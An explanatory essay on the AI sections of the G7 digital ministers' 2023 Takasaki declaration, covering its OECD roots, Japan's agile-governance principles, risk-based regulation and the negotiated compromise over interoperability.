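# The AI commitments of the G7 digital ministers' declaration at Takasaki, April 2023

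## The Takasaki meeting and what its declaration meant by responsible AI

The digital and technology ministers of the Group of Seven (G7) adopted the Takasaki declaration, a statement on digital policy, on 30 April 2023, after two days of talks in Takasaki, in Japan's Gunma prefecture. Ten of its 59 paragraphs concern artificial intelligence (AI), and a short action plan on AI accompanies them. The ministers met five months after the release of ChatGPT, the chatbot that had brought generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) into the daily news, but most of what they wrote about AI continued a series of international texts that began in 2016.

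### The forum and the delegates

The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. The Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *G7*, traces the group to the early 1970s, when the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates collapsed and the 1973 oil crisis followed. The leaders of six countries held the first summit in 1975, and Canada joined a year later. The forum has no treaty or secretariat. Its presidency rotates among the members each year, and the country holding it sets the priorities and organises the meetings.

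The declaration is not a treaty, so no court can enforce it. The German Federal Ministry of Health, in *The Group of Seven*, describes G7 decisions as not legally binding but of considerable political impact, because the members together carry so much weight and because other countries and international organisations look to their decisions. The pressure is reputational, since a government that has signed up to a promise can expect its peers and its own public to bring it up later. Some outsiders also track these promises systematically. According to the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2020), the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has reported every year since 1996 on how far members kept the main promises of their leaders' summits. A ministers' declaration ranks below a leaders' one, and the Takasaki ministers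 only "encourage" the leaders to take note, at the Hiroshima summit three weeks later, of what the ministers had discussed.

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023, and three of its government departments organised the meeting jointly, so their ministers shared the chair: Taro Kono (digital transformation), Takeaki Matsumoto (internal affairs and communications) and Yasutoshi Nishimura (economy, trade and industry). The declaration does not name the other delegates, but the hosts' accounts of one-to-one talks held alongside the main sessions do. METI's *“G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma” Held* (2023), a release from Nishimura's ministry, lists Margrethe Vestager, executive vice-president of the European Commission; the French and German digital ministers, Jean-Noël Barrot and Volker Wissing; Paul Scully, a junior minister from the United Kingdom; Valentino Valentini,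 Italy's vice minister of enterprises; and Nathaniel Fick, the US State Department's ambassador at large for digital policy. For Canada, the Digital Agency's *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting in Takasaki, Gumma* (2023) names Francis Bilodeau, an associate deputy minister, which is a civil service post. Going by these lists, some of the people who settled the text were not ministers.

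India, Indonesia and Ukraine came as guests, as did five international organisations: the United Nations, the World Bank, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They joined the discussions, but the declaration represents only the G7's views.

### The layout of the declaration

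The G7 (2023) declaration covers six themes, in this order: cross-border data flows, secure digital infrastructure, internet governance, emerging and disruptive technologies, AI, and competition in digital markets. Each of the first three themes has at least one annex, for a total of four, and Annex 5 covers AI. Annex 5 is titled "G7 Action Plan for promoting global interoperability between tools for trustworthy AI", where interoperability means the ability of different countries' rules to work together.

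The AI section runs from paragraph 39 to 48. Two other paragraphs are also relevant. In paragraph 4 the ministers tie AI, biotechnology and quantum technology to democratic principles, and in paragraph 34 they list principles for governing new technologies in general. The rest of the declaration mentions AI only in passing.

### The OECD AI Principles

Nearly everything in the declaration's AI section is based on the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which the ministers call the OECD AI Principles. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD has 38 member countries, including all seven G7 countries. Its recommendations, like G7 declarations, have no legal force, but the OECD describes them as a political commitment that governments are expected to do their best to meet.

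The Recommendation has five principles, addressed to everyone involved with AI. Under their current headings, slightly shortened, they are:

1. **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** AI should serve people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequalities.
2. **Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values.** This covers fairness and privacy too, and those who build or run AI systems should provide safeguards, such as the capacity for human oversight.
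3. **Transparency and explainability.** People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those it harms should be able to challenge its output.
4. **Robustness, security and safety.** Systems should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse.
5. **Accountability.** Those who build or run a system answer for it, keep its data and decisions traceable, and manage its risks throughout its life.

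Five recommendations to governments follow: invest in research, support the development of the data and computing that AI needs, adopt policies that help bring trustworthy AI into use, prepare workers, and cooperate internationally.

The Takasaki ministers were working from the 2019 version of the OECD principles, in which the second principle had the shorter heading "human-centred values and fairness". The OECD has revised the text twice since. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI. In May 2024 it added material on disinformation, on misuse and on people's ability to override or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. It also gave new emphasis to interoperable governance, which the G7 ministers had made the subject of their action plan a year earlier. When the OECD published *Evolving with innovation*, an article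 on the 2024 update, 47 jurisdictions had endorsed the principles, including the European Union.

### The Global Partnership and the standards bodies

Two other kinds of institution recur in the AI paragraphs. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) began as a Canadian and French idea. The *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Global Affairs Canada, 2018), issued in June 2018, promoted "human-centric artificial intelligence grounded in human rights", and the two governments went on to propose an international panel of experts. Fourteen countries and the European Union launched the partnership in June 2020. Their *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (GPAI, 2020) gave it the task of closing the gap between theory and practice through research and applied projects, with a secretariat at the OECD and centres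 of expertise in Montréal and Paris. In July 2024 the OECD announced that it and GPAI had formed an integrated partnership of 44 countries (OECD, 2024).

Standards development organisations (SDOs) write technical standards, which are agreed specifications that help a buyer or an inspector in one country understand a product from another. They include the ITU, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Companies do much of the work in these bodies, and the G7 ministers want that to continue. In paragraph 43 they encourage standards made through "private sector-led multistakeholder processes", and in paragraph 44 they promise to help small firms, start-ups and academics take part. In their 2016 declaration, the G7 ministers already wanted standards for information technology to be voluntary and led primarily by industry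 (G7, 2016).

### The history in paragraph 39

The AI section opens with the ministers' account of their earlier work on AI. They write that "in 2016, we initiated an international discussion on AI principles," that this discussion helped lead to the OECD principles of 2019, and that they supported the launch of GPAI in 2020.

The claim about 2016 is roughly right, but "we" gives the whole group credit for what began as a Japanese proposal. The 2016 meeting took place in Takamatsu, also under a Japanese presidency. Two weeks beforehand, The Japan Times (2016) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Sanae Takaichi, then the communications minister, would present eight principles for AI research, including respect for human dignity and protection of privacy. Tsuchiya (2018) recorded in slides for a United Nations forum on the information society that Takaichi proposed guidelines as a "non-regulatory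 and non-binding international framework" and that the participating countries agreed.

AI appears only once in the text they adopted, however, in a list of emerging technologies between 5G and robotics, with no principles attached. In the annex, G7 members listed projects on which they would welcome partners, and only Japan, Germany and Italy listed exchanging information on "possible principles in development of networked AI". *Results of G-7 Ministerial Conference on Information and Communications Technology* (2016), from the host, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, reports that the ministers "agreed" on the internet of things and on data flows, but uses "Japan proposed" for AI.

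The other members took up the subject over the next two years. In Turin in September 2017, G7 ministers adopted an annex on "human centric AI" (G7, 2017), in which they credited the Takamatsu meeting with starting the debate and looked to the OECD for support. In March 2018, innovation ministers issued a statement on AI in Montréal. That June, G7 leaders committed in the *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* to "endeavour to promote human-centric AI".

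It is harder to tell how much the OECD principles owe to all this. The OECD, in its own account of how they were made, starts with a forum it held in 2016 and mentions no G7 meeting. A group of more than 50 experts did the groundwork, meeting four times between September 2018 and February 2019. "Helped pave the way" seems a fair description of the G7's part, as long as it isn't taken to mean that the G7 wrote the principles. The link to GPAI is more direct. *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, FCC Singapore's reprint of the official notice, records that G7 science ministers agreed on the launch in May 2020, a month before it happened.

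### Responsible, human-centric, trustworthy

The heading above paragraph 39 is "Responsible AI and Global AI Governance". The phrase "responsible AI" occurs once more in the declaration, in the list of topics in paragraph 8, and the action plan refers to "responsible AI innovation". The ministers don't define the term in any of these places, and the Japanese version of the G7 (2023) text has no definition either. They also don't promise to pursue responsible AI. The South China Morning Post ran its story under a headline about the G7 agreeing to do so, which is a natural reading of the section title but overstates what the section contains.

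The phrase "responsible AI" was already in use. GPAI had a working group called Responsible AI, and the OECD principles concern the "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". The OECD's wording, at least, suggests that "responsible" describes people and "trustworthy" describes systems. The declaration mostly fits that pattern. In paragraph 47 the ministers ask how to "responsibly utilise" generative AI, and in paragraph 4 they stress the need for technology companies "to behave responsibly".

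Paragraph 4 is the only place where the ministers ask anything of technology companies in general in connection with AI, and the request differs between the English and Japanese versions. In English, the ministers go on to "reinforce our commitment" to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a 2011 framework under which states must protect people from abuses by companies and companies must respect human rights. The word "our" makes this the governments' commitment. The Japanese sentence has no "our", and its grammar makes the companies the ones who are to act responsibly, strengthen their commitment to the UN principles and protect against abuses. Neither version includes a penalty or a way to check compliance.

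The declaration's key terms for responsible AI are in paragraph 42, where the ministers commit themselves to "human-centric and trustworthy AI based on the OECD AI Principles". The G7 had used "human-centric" since Turin, where ministers applied it to technology developed in harmony with "our laws, our policies and our values". "Trustworthy" comes from the OECD text, which does not define it separately but gives it meaning through the five principles taken together. These give a government a list of aims, with qualifiers such as "appropriate to the context", but no test for whether a given system is trustworthy. The ministers seem to have seen the gap, since in paragraph 43 they call for "tools for trustworthy AI", meaning the laws, voluntary frameworks, technical standards and methods of checking that would allow people to compare one system with another.

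Paragraph 42 also contains the section's only outright statement of opposition, to the "misuse and abuse of AI" against democratic values, free speech and human rights. The ministers name no country, though in paragraph 25 they condemn "digital authoritarianism" in connection with internet shutdowns and mass surveillance. The Washington think tank CSIS notes in *The Path to Trustworthy AI* that the concern in the G7 texts of that spring was not with AI's inherent risks, such as lack of predictability. That is accurate for this sentence, which is about people misusing AI, but less accurate for the whole paragraph, which refers to the OECD principles and so includes robustness and safety.

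### How to weigh the verbs

The declaration has no legal force, so its verbs show how much the ministers have taken on. No official scale ranks these verbs, but researchers who score summit promises have had to build one. Juricevic (2000), in *Compliance with G8 Commitments*, classified "We reaffirm our commitment" as maintaining the status quo, because the speaker is continuing something begun earlier. "Recognise" is weaker still, since a government can recognise a need and do nothing about it. "Resolve" and "plan" refer to future action, while "endorse" describes an act that is complete when the text is adopted.

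| Paragraph | Verb | What the ministers attach it to | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | reaffirm our commitment | promoting human-centric and trustworthy AI | old promise repeated |
| 43 | recognise | that members' approaches may vary | acknowledgement |
| 44 | are committed to | supporting participation in standards bodies | promise |
| 44 | resolve | to promote international technical standards | intention |
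| 45 | reassert | that AI rules should be risk-based and forward-looking | view repeated |
| 46 | recognise | that AI rules should fit the context of use | acknowledgement |
| 47 | recognise | the need to take stock of generative AI | acknowledgement |
| 47 | plan to convene | G7 discussions on generative AI | intention to hold an event |
| 48 | endorse | the AI action plan | adoption of a document |

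Small differences in wording don't mean much here. Paragraph 45 uses both "reaffirm" and "reassert", but the Japanese version uses the same verb for both. Dates are more informative. No promise in the AI section has one, and the nearest thing is the wish to take stock of generative AI "in the near term". The ministers do give a date six paragraphs later, on competition policy, where they plan a summit for "the fall of 2023".

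## The five principles for governing new technologies

Several newspapers reported that the G7 ministers had agreed on five principles for AI. *G-7 ministers agree on 5 principles to govern AI, emerging tech* (Lam, 2023), a first-day story for the Japanese news agency Kyodo, listed them as democracy, human rights, the rule of law, due process and making use of the opportunities that innovation brings. The wording comes from paragraph 34 of the declaration, which is about emerging technologies in general, and the ministers name only four principles there. The declaration's AI section has no such list.

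### Four principles or five

In paragraph 34, the G7 ministers say that rapid innovation brings benefits but also calls for thought about governance, effects on society and misuse. They acknowledge a need for "agile, more distributed and multi-stakeholder governance and legal frameworks". These frameworks should put democracy, human rights, due process and the rule of law into practice "while harnessing the opportunities of innovation".

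In the ministers' sentence, innovation comes after the word "while", so it describes how governments should apply the other four principles. The frameworks exist to serve those four, and governments should maintain innovation as they apply them. The wording could matter in an argument, because if all five were simply listed, innovation would rank level with human rights and a government could trade one against the other.

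The count of five comes from the Japanese side. METI, the industry ministry, wrote in its release that participants had agreed with "innovation friendly governance", also known as the "five principles of agile governance". It listed this under emerging technologies, where its minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, had proposed the topic. Under AI, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma* (2023) lists only the action plan and the talks on generative AI. METI's release is dated Sunday 30 April, but Kyodo and Nikkei wrote about five principles on Saturday 29 April, before the ministers had adopted the text, so the reporters probably got the number from a briefing by the hosts.

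They also disagreed about what the principles were for. Lam describes them as principles for developing "agile forms of governance", which is close to the text. The headline of KrASIA's *G-7 ministers agree to ‘five principles’ for assessing AI risks*, a reprint from Nikkei Asia, presents them as a way to assess risk. The Spokesman-Review's *G-7 digital ministers pledge to promote safe, ‘responsible AI’*, a story from the Yomiuri, describes them as principles for the "appropriate use" of new technologies. Paragraph 34 is about how to design rules, and contains no method for assessing risk or instructions for users.

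The reporters were right that the paragraph covers AI. In paragraph 35, the ministers mention AI as one of the subjects of the discussions behind it. The paragraph also adds "rule of law" and "due process", which do not appear in the AI section.

### Where agile governance came from

Agile governance is METI's term for rules that governments, companies and the people affected keep revising together, instead of fixing them in advance. Chizuru Suga, a METI official, describes how the idea began in an account published in the World Economic Forum's *Five Years of the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Japan* (2023). While helping to oversee financial technology, Suga saw laws become obsolete a year after regulators updated them. Suga and a group of lawyers proposed replacing Japan's separate laws for each industry with more flexible rules that cut across industries. People liked the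 proposal, but little changed. In 2018 Suga became the first head of a Tokyo centre that the Forum had founded with METI and a Japanese think tank. Agile governance became one of the centre's projects.

Hiroki Habuka, a law professor at Kyoto University who helped develop the idea, explained the reasoning in a 2021 text on the transcript archive SayIt. Traditional governance assumes that society is simple and predictable enough for a government to write suitable rules by itself. Digital technology makes society too complex and quick to change for that, so businesses, individuals and communities have to share the work. METI (2022) connects the idea to "Society 5.0", the Japanese government's name for a society that closely integrates digital and physical systems.

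The ministry planned its approach to the G7 months ahead. METI's *Society5.0 における新たなガバナンスモデル検討会 第 18 回 議事録* (2022), the minutes of a study group meeting on 28 December 2022, records an official explaining that a recommendation from government alone would have less legitimacy than one written with experts and businesses. A taskforce with experts from the G7 countries would therefore make the recommendation. The final aim was agreement among G7 ministers. The Forum and Habuka, who was a member of the study group, had already written a first draft, which Habuka described as a short statement of what the group had been discussing for three years.

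The Forum's Tokyo centre launched this Taskforce on Governance for a Digitalized Society in March 2023 and acted as its secretariat. In April it published the result, *Governance Principles for a Society Based on Cyber-Physical Systems*. On 28 April, the day before the ministers met, METI and the Forum held a Digital Transformation Summit near Takasaki. The taskforce presented its recommendations there, with Nishimura attending.

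So the idea started in the ministry, passed through an expert group and came back to the ministry's own minister as advice. This makes paragraph 34 weak evidence of a demand from outside government, or from outside Japan. It doesn't make the taskforce a front, because the draft changed along the way. In December, one of its four general headings was judicial review of due process. In April, that heading was gone and the new first heading was about exploring the possibilities of the technology.

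The World Economic Forum says that the principles were "later reflected in the ministerial statement", which is true but incomplete. The ministers acknowledged "the need for a possible common approach" based on the taskforce's input, and in paragraph 35 they recognised a need to consider what stakeholders had suggested. They endorsed the AI action plan, but they did not endorse the paper.

### What the taskforce meant by each principle

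Paragraph 34 names its principles without explaining them, so the taskforce paper is the best guide to what they might mean. The paper covers cyber-physical systems, such as self-driving cars and smart cities, which are networks that collect data, analyse it with algorithms in real time and act on the physical world.

The taskforce applies the rule of law to private power as well as public. It is concerned with what it calls "architectural power", which people exercise through the design of a system. A locked gate controls where people walk without any law against trespass, and software can control people in a similar way. The taskforce argues that most people will be unable to avoid these systems, so the code and algorithms, like laws, need a legitimate reason that is consistent with human rights.

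Due process normally means that a state must follow fair procedures before it acts against someone. The taskforce extends the duty to anyone who develops, deploys or operates a system. They should evaluate the system's consequences themselves, take feedback from the people it affects, and keep its design and operation up to date. This approach is agile because the system's fairness depends on continual checking and revision.

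The paper has no separate heading for democracy. The taskforce wants its fair procedures to be part of the existing democratic system, and it expects code to be more legitimate if the people it affects have a say in its design. It concedes that most citizens would struggle to follow the technical questions and suggests experts and digital tools to help them.

Human rights set the standard for what counts as a legitimate reason. The taskforce also wants legal remedies, through complaints procedures, neutral mediators or the courts, for people left out of the design of a system that significantly affects them. A bad outcome alone would not qualify someone for these remedies.

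Innovation is the main aim, and the other principles support it. In the first principle, the taskforce calls on G7 countries to "fully explore the potential" of these systems to benefit the economy and help address problems such as climate change and ageing.

The taskforce also proposed ways of enforcing all this, including certification, effective sanctions and new rules on liability, but most of them are missing from paragraph 34. Its options for liability include strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not at fault, and making the company prove that it was not at fault. Another option is for prosecutors to hold off charging a company that cooperates and reforms. The ministers mention "legal frameworks" but give no details. Their AI section lists "assurance techniques", which loosely resemble certification, among the tools for trustworthy AI, but it contains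 nothing similar to the proposals on liability and sanctions.

No public source explains the omission, but liability had been a sensitive subject in the ministry's study group. Members warned that companies would read "strict liability" as tighter regulation, and one suggested calling it "strict liability with conditions for exemption" to make a better first impression.

### An illustration: a hiring system

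Suppose that a large retailer uses AI to screen job applications, and the system rejects an applicant before anyone has read the form. Paragraph 34 covers emerging technologies of all kinds, so it applies here even though a screening program is not an obvious cyber-physical system. KrASIA reported that the G7's planned standards for assessing AI would address discrimination in hiring, among other issues.

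As the taskforce understands the rule of law, the retailer has power over the applicant and needs a legitimate reason for how it uses that power, so it can't refuse to explain its software by calling it a private matter. Rejecting people because of their race would clearly fail this test. The system might instead mark down applicants who live far away because such employees have tended to leave sooner. The retailer would then have some reason for its decision, but the practice might also exclude most applicants from a minority group that lives in one part of the city. The taskforce gives no threshold for how large such an effect may be.

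Due process would oblige the retailer to look at whom the system rejects, listen to complaints and correct any problems it finds. It doesn't settle whether the applicant must be told that software made the decision, or can insist that a person review it. One member of the study group noted that Japan's approach to AI is human-centred but does not make human involvement compulsory. Constant revision also has a drawback for applicants, since someone whom the system rejects in March might have passed in April. Another member pointed out that due process has traditionally protected people from surprise, and that rules which change too often can upset their plans.

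The principle of democracy suggests that applicants should have a say in how the system works. But they do not know one another and have no organisation, so the retailer would probably choose who speaks for them. The study group discussed a similar problem, in which everyone formally takes part but most people go along with the strongest participant. Officials admitted they had not yet dealt with it adequately.

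The principle of human rights rules out discrimination, but the taskforce's remedy may not help this applicant. If the retailer had consulted a trade union or a jobseekers' group about the design, the applicant would find it hard to claim exclusion, even if the score was wrong, and would have to rely on ordinary discrimination law. The principle of innovation counts against banning such systems outright, but it does not settle whether the retailer should switch this one off while it investigates a suspected bias.

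### Are the principles too general?

One objection to principles like these is that they can't decide a case. A member of the study group raised a similar point in December 2022, saying that courts did not at the time grant relief based on abstractions such as agile governance or due process, and doubting whether a company harmed by a flawed process could win. The hiring example supports this objection. When the facts are in dispute, the answer has to come from a more specific rule. The European Union was already working on such a rule. As KrASIA described it, the EU's draft AI law would allow high-risk systems in employment only if they met certain standards.

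A defender could reply that general principles still exclude some conduct and shape later rules. A retailer that never checked its system, or refused to hear complaints about it, would fall short of the taskforce's principles however they are interpreted. Someone who consulted the paper while drafting a law on automated hiring would have to think about feedback, revision and remedies.

That defence of the taskforce's paper is fair, but it works less well for paragraph 34, where the ministers kept the names of the principles and left out most of the content that would rule anything out. Their text applies to frameworks, not to companies, and any G7 government could say that its existing laws already respect the rule of law and human rights. The new element is the call for governance that is both agile and open to many participants. These aims conflict because consulting more people takes longer.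 METI's officials told the study group that they regarded speed and broad participation as a trade-off, but the ministers ask for both without saying which should take priority.

### The formula after Takasaki

The G7 (2024) declaration, adopted in Verona and Trento in March 2024 under Italy's presidency, reaffirms an "unwavering commitment" to the same four principles, again "while harnessing the opportunities of innovation". This sounds firmer than acknowledging a need, but the sentence comes in a general passage about the economy, just before one on support for markets, and it no longer mentions agile governance. The G7 countries professed the remaining values long before anyone in Tokyo wrote about cyber-physical systems.

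AI still took up much of the agenda when the G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026. The Digital Agency's *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2026) lists secure AI and AI adoption as two of the meeting's four priorities. This time the ministers issued a numbered set of principles, but on a narrower subject, the safety of minors online. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026) lists these principles, which include specific measures such as parental controls.

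## Risk-based rules and the compromise between Europe, the United States and Japan

The G7 governments came to Takasaki with different ideas about how to regulate AI. The European Union was writing a binding law, the United States relied mainly on guidance, and Japan hoped the group would avoid strict rules made in advance. Paragraphs 43 to 46 of the declaration cover regulation, and their wording allowed each government to carry on as before. Newspaper reports suggest that an earlier draft would have committed the governments to more.

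### Three positions in April 2023

The EU had been discussing its AI Act since 2021. The draft set conditions for high-risk systems in education, medical care and employment. On 27 April, two days before the Takasaki meeting, European lawmakers reached a preliminary agreement on a new version that included copyright measures for generative AI, according to Reuters' *G7 should adopt 'risk-based' AI regulation, ministers say* (2023). Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission expected a political agreement within the year.

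The EU's member states were less settled on how to regulate AI. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French digital minister, wanted innovation to continue within "guardrails" and said that France would make exceptions for small developers under the new law (Sawt Beirut, *G7 should adopt ‘risk-based’ AI regulation, ministers say*, a longer version of the Reuters story). In June the German government told its parliament that it had not yet decided its position on regulating generative AI (Bundesregierung, *G-7-Digitalministertreffen in Japan*, 2023).

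The US Commerce Department was asking for suggestions on how to audit AI systems, an early stage of making policy. According to Dawn, President Joe Biden had said that month that it remained to be seen whether AI was dangerous. But four federal agencies issued a joint statement on AI in the week before the meeting, according to Sustainable Investor's *G7 Ministers Outline Actions to Contain AI Risks*.

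Japan stated its position most explicitly. Yasutoshi Nishimura, the industry minister, said just before the talks that Japan hoped the G7 would agree on "agile or flexible governance, rather than preemptive, catch-all regulation". The Japanese government was about to set up a council on AI strategy, but had taken no direct steps towards regulation.

### What the ministers' wording allows

In paragraph 45 the ministers call for AI rules that are "risk-based and forward-looking to preserve an open and enabling environment" for developing and using the technology. Risk-based rules are stricter for uses of AI that could do more harm. The sentence presents openness as the purpose of these rules and mentions "mitigating its risks" only at the end, after "while". Paragraph 34, on new technologies in general, puts innovation in that final position instead.

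Europe could count "risk-based" as a gain, since the term is the usual description of its AI Act. Vestager told Reuters that the outcome showed "we are definitely not alone in this". Japan and the United States could count the "open and enabling environment" as a gain. "Risk-based" could also satisfy Nishimura's objection to catch-all regulation, which treats all AI alike. He had opposed "preemptive" regulation too, but the declaration's paragraph does not stop a government from imposing duties before a system goes on sale, and "forward-looking" could even support doing so.

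The governments presented the result differently in their own summaries. The German digital ministry wrote of accompanying AI's rapid development with "clear rules and standards" in a press release that opposition members quoted in their questions to the German government. A one-page summary from Japan's Cabinet Office, *G７デジタル・技術大臣会合の閣僚宣言における「責任あるAIとAIガバナンス」のポイント*, covers democratic values and interoperability but leaves out "risk-based".

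The declaration describes what AI "policies and regulations" should be like but doesn't commit the ministers to passing any laws, so a government with no AI law can comply through its policies. Sawt Beirut reworded the opening of the Reuters story to say that the G7 had agreed to "implement" risk-based legislation, which goes well beyond the declaration.

In paragraph 43, the ministers recognise that "like-minded approaches and policy instruments" for achieving trustworthy AI "may vary across G7 members". CSIS leaves out the start of this sentence when quoting it, which makes the "common vision and goal" itself seem to vary. In the full sentence, the governments share the goal but differ over how to reach it.

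The ministers add in paragraph 46 that rules should suit the context in which people use AI, including "geographic, sectoral and ethical aspects". An American official could cite "sectoral" to support leaving AI to each industry's existing regulators. A European official could point out that the AI Act also takes context into account, because it grades systems by their use. It is hard to think of any G7 government's AI policy in 2023 that would conflict with these paragraphs. Even Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT rested on data protection, which paragraph 45 lists among the values that rules should protect.

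### How a law and a guideline can both be risk-based

Risk-based rules become stricter as the possible harm grows, and they can be binding or voluntary. CSIS compares the EU's AI Act with the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. The Act sorts systems into four categories based on their purpose and user. Social scoring by governments is "unacceptable", for example, while AI in critical infrastructure is "high-risk" if it could endanger life or health. The two lower categories are limited risk and minimal or low risk. Under the NIST framework, an organisation assesses each system separately, by how serious and how likely the harm would be.

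Under the EU's approach, the retailer that screens job applications with AI would have duties even if it were sure that its program was fair, because lawmakers have already decided that employment is a sensitive area. Under the American framework, the retailer itself would estimate how often the program wrongly rejects people and how badly this affects them, and it might conclude that the risk was low. The framework is voluntary, so the retailer could also skip this exercise, though discrimination law would still apply.

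The two approaches therefore differ over who judges the risk and what happens to a company that ignores it, and the G7's term leaves both questions open. Hiroki Habuka, writing for CSIS, concludes that the term's shared meaning may be little more than the general principle that regulation should be necessary and proportional. That seems right for the declaration, although Habuka helped develop Japan's idea of agile governance and so was not a neutral observer.

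The ministers chose interoperability as a way to handle the differences that remained. Unlike harmonised rules, interoperable rules can differ between countries, as long as a company can meet several sets without starting afresh for each. The retailer's supplier might, for instance, test its program for bias once, following an international standard, and show the results to regulators in several countries. This works only if the test is valid under each country's law. CSIS notes that the G7 texts do not explicitly address this link between standards and regulations, and that companies could still face inconsistent demands if governments fail to align the two.

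### The phrase that disappeared

The only detailed account of the bargaining comes from the Yomiuri Shimbun, a Japanese newspaper that obtained drafts of the declaration and action plan in mid-April. Asia News Network's *G7 digital ministers to adopt action plan on AI* (2023), a Yomiuri story from 20 April, describes a plan for "coherent governance" in which G7 members would share technology and evaluation criteria. Each country was then regulating AI under its own laws.

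The Yomiuri's second story, which Asia News Network (2023) carried on 2 May, describes what happened to that plan. The drafts had called for the G7 to aim at consistent AI rules, which Europe "strongly resisted", according to the paper's sources. The negotiators had also considered a phrase about assessing AI models under common standards, but it is not in the final text. At Takasaki the EU tried to make talks between governments on AI rules a "long-term goal", and the ministers eventually agreed, on Japan's initiative, to include the word "interoperability".

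The Europeans had the strictest plans for regulation but opposed common rules. According to the Yomiuri, they feared that Japan and the United States would push for lighter regulation in any common position, making it harder for the EU to impose its own rules. This is plausible, since the AI Act was still under negotiation and a weaker G7 standard would have given its critics an argument. But the paper presents the motive as something people believed, without attributing it to a European official. It also treats "Europe" as a single side, so it is unclear whether France, Germany and Italy resisted as strongly as the Commission did.

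Other reports confirm that common standards were under discussion. In *G7 digital leaders agree to examine cross-border data transfers*, a story for the regulatory news service MLex, Sekiguchi (2023) wrote that the ministers had discussed the need for shared standards for evaluating risk, to help users and companies understand what each country prohibits. Nikkei's story, which KrASIA reprinted, went further and described an agreed plan for "uniform standards", while noting that the G7 would respect each country's regulations. The claims about European resistance and Japan's part in the compromise come only from one newspaper and its unnamed sources.

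### Comparing the reports with the adopted text

The declaration cannot show who argued for what, but it does allow a check on the reporters' information.

| Reported before adoption | Source | In the adopted declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent governance with shared evaluation criteria | Asia News Network | No; paragraph 43 has "interoperability between AI governance frameworks" |
| OECD analysis of AI policies | Asia News Network | Yes, in paragraph 47 |
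| A casebook of measures against false information | Asia News Network | Yes, in paragraph 28 |
| A meeting of competition authorities in autumn 2023 | Asia News Network | Yes, in paragraph 53 |
| Uniform standards for assessing AI | KrASIA | No; paragraph 43 has "comparable assessment and evaluation" |
| Human supervision of AI | KrASIA | No |
| Storage of training data | KrASIA | No; Nikkei expected this in the later standards |
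| Protection of privacy | KrASIA | Yes, as a general value in paragraph 45 |
| Defences for AI against cyberattacks | KrASIA | No |

The Yomiuri's draft was probably genuine, because so many of its other details match the final text, and this makes the absence of "coherent governance" more significant. The remaining wording also looks like a weaker version of the idea that the paper says disappeared. In paragraph 43, the ministers write that tools for trustworthy AI "can allow for the comparable assessment and evaluation of AI systems". This describes what the tools could make possible but doesn't commit the ministers to using the same ones.

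The items in Nikkei's story that are missing from the declaration are harder to interpret. Negotiators may have removed them at a late stage, or the reporters may have confused plans for future standards with the contents of the declaration.

The name of the action plan may also reflect the bargaining. Its adopted title refers to interoperability "between tools for trustworthy AI", but Japan's Cabinet Office gives an English title with "between AI governance frameworks", and the provisional Japanese translation, the G7's *AI ガバナンスの相互運用性を促進等するためのアクションプラン*, also has "AI governance". "Tools" is the less sensitive word because it covers technical standards and audits as well as laws. These two versions could be left over from an earlier draft, or officials may have wanted a clearer name. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications used the adopted title in English on the day the meeting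 ended, in *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma* (2023).

### What came of the AI action plan

The G7 (2023) action plan, Annex 5 of the declaration, has four main parts and takes up about a page. It has no deadlines, budget or list of responsible ministries. The G7 leaders adopted it at their Hiroshima summit on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted G7 declaration including Action Plan for promoting global interoperability*.

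The ministers resolve to raise awareness of international work on AI standards, help people take part in it and encourage the adoption of the results. When German members of parliament asked what their government was doing about the related promises in paragraph 43, the government listed a planned centre for AI quality, research funding, a roadmap for AI standards and the work of its cybersecurity office in bodies such as ISO. Many of these activities already existed, and the government did not present any of them as a result of Takasaki. In their March 2024 declaration, the G7 ministers reaffirmed their support for standards led by the private sector, and by 2026 the group had a network of contacts on digital standards.

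The ministers "endeavor to promote dialogue" through a workshop or roundtable, where experts would discuss how different countries' frameworks could work together, along with risk assessment, auditing and possible certification. The topics also included help for small firms that operate internationally. The ministers don't mention the event in their declarations of December 2025 or May 2026, so it is unclear from these whether it took place. In May 2026 they announce new expert discussions to improve the "comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks". This is close to the workshop's purpose, so any earlier event evidently left some of that work unfinished.

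Work with international organisations has the clearest result. An OECD expert group planned to map the main approaches to AI risk, including those of NIST, the EU, ISO and UNESCO, onto a single framework. The OECD's *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* reports that all the frameworks it analysed follow a similar process, and that in some cases the process is functionally equivalent. This suggests that a company could reuse much of its work on risk from one country to the next. Legal differences remain, since two countries can require similar checks but disagree about whether a system may go on sale afterwards.

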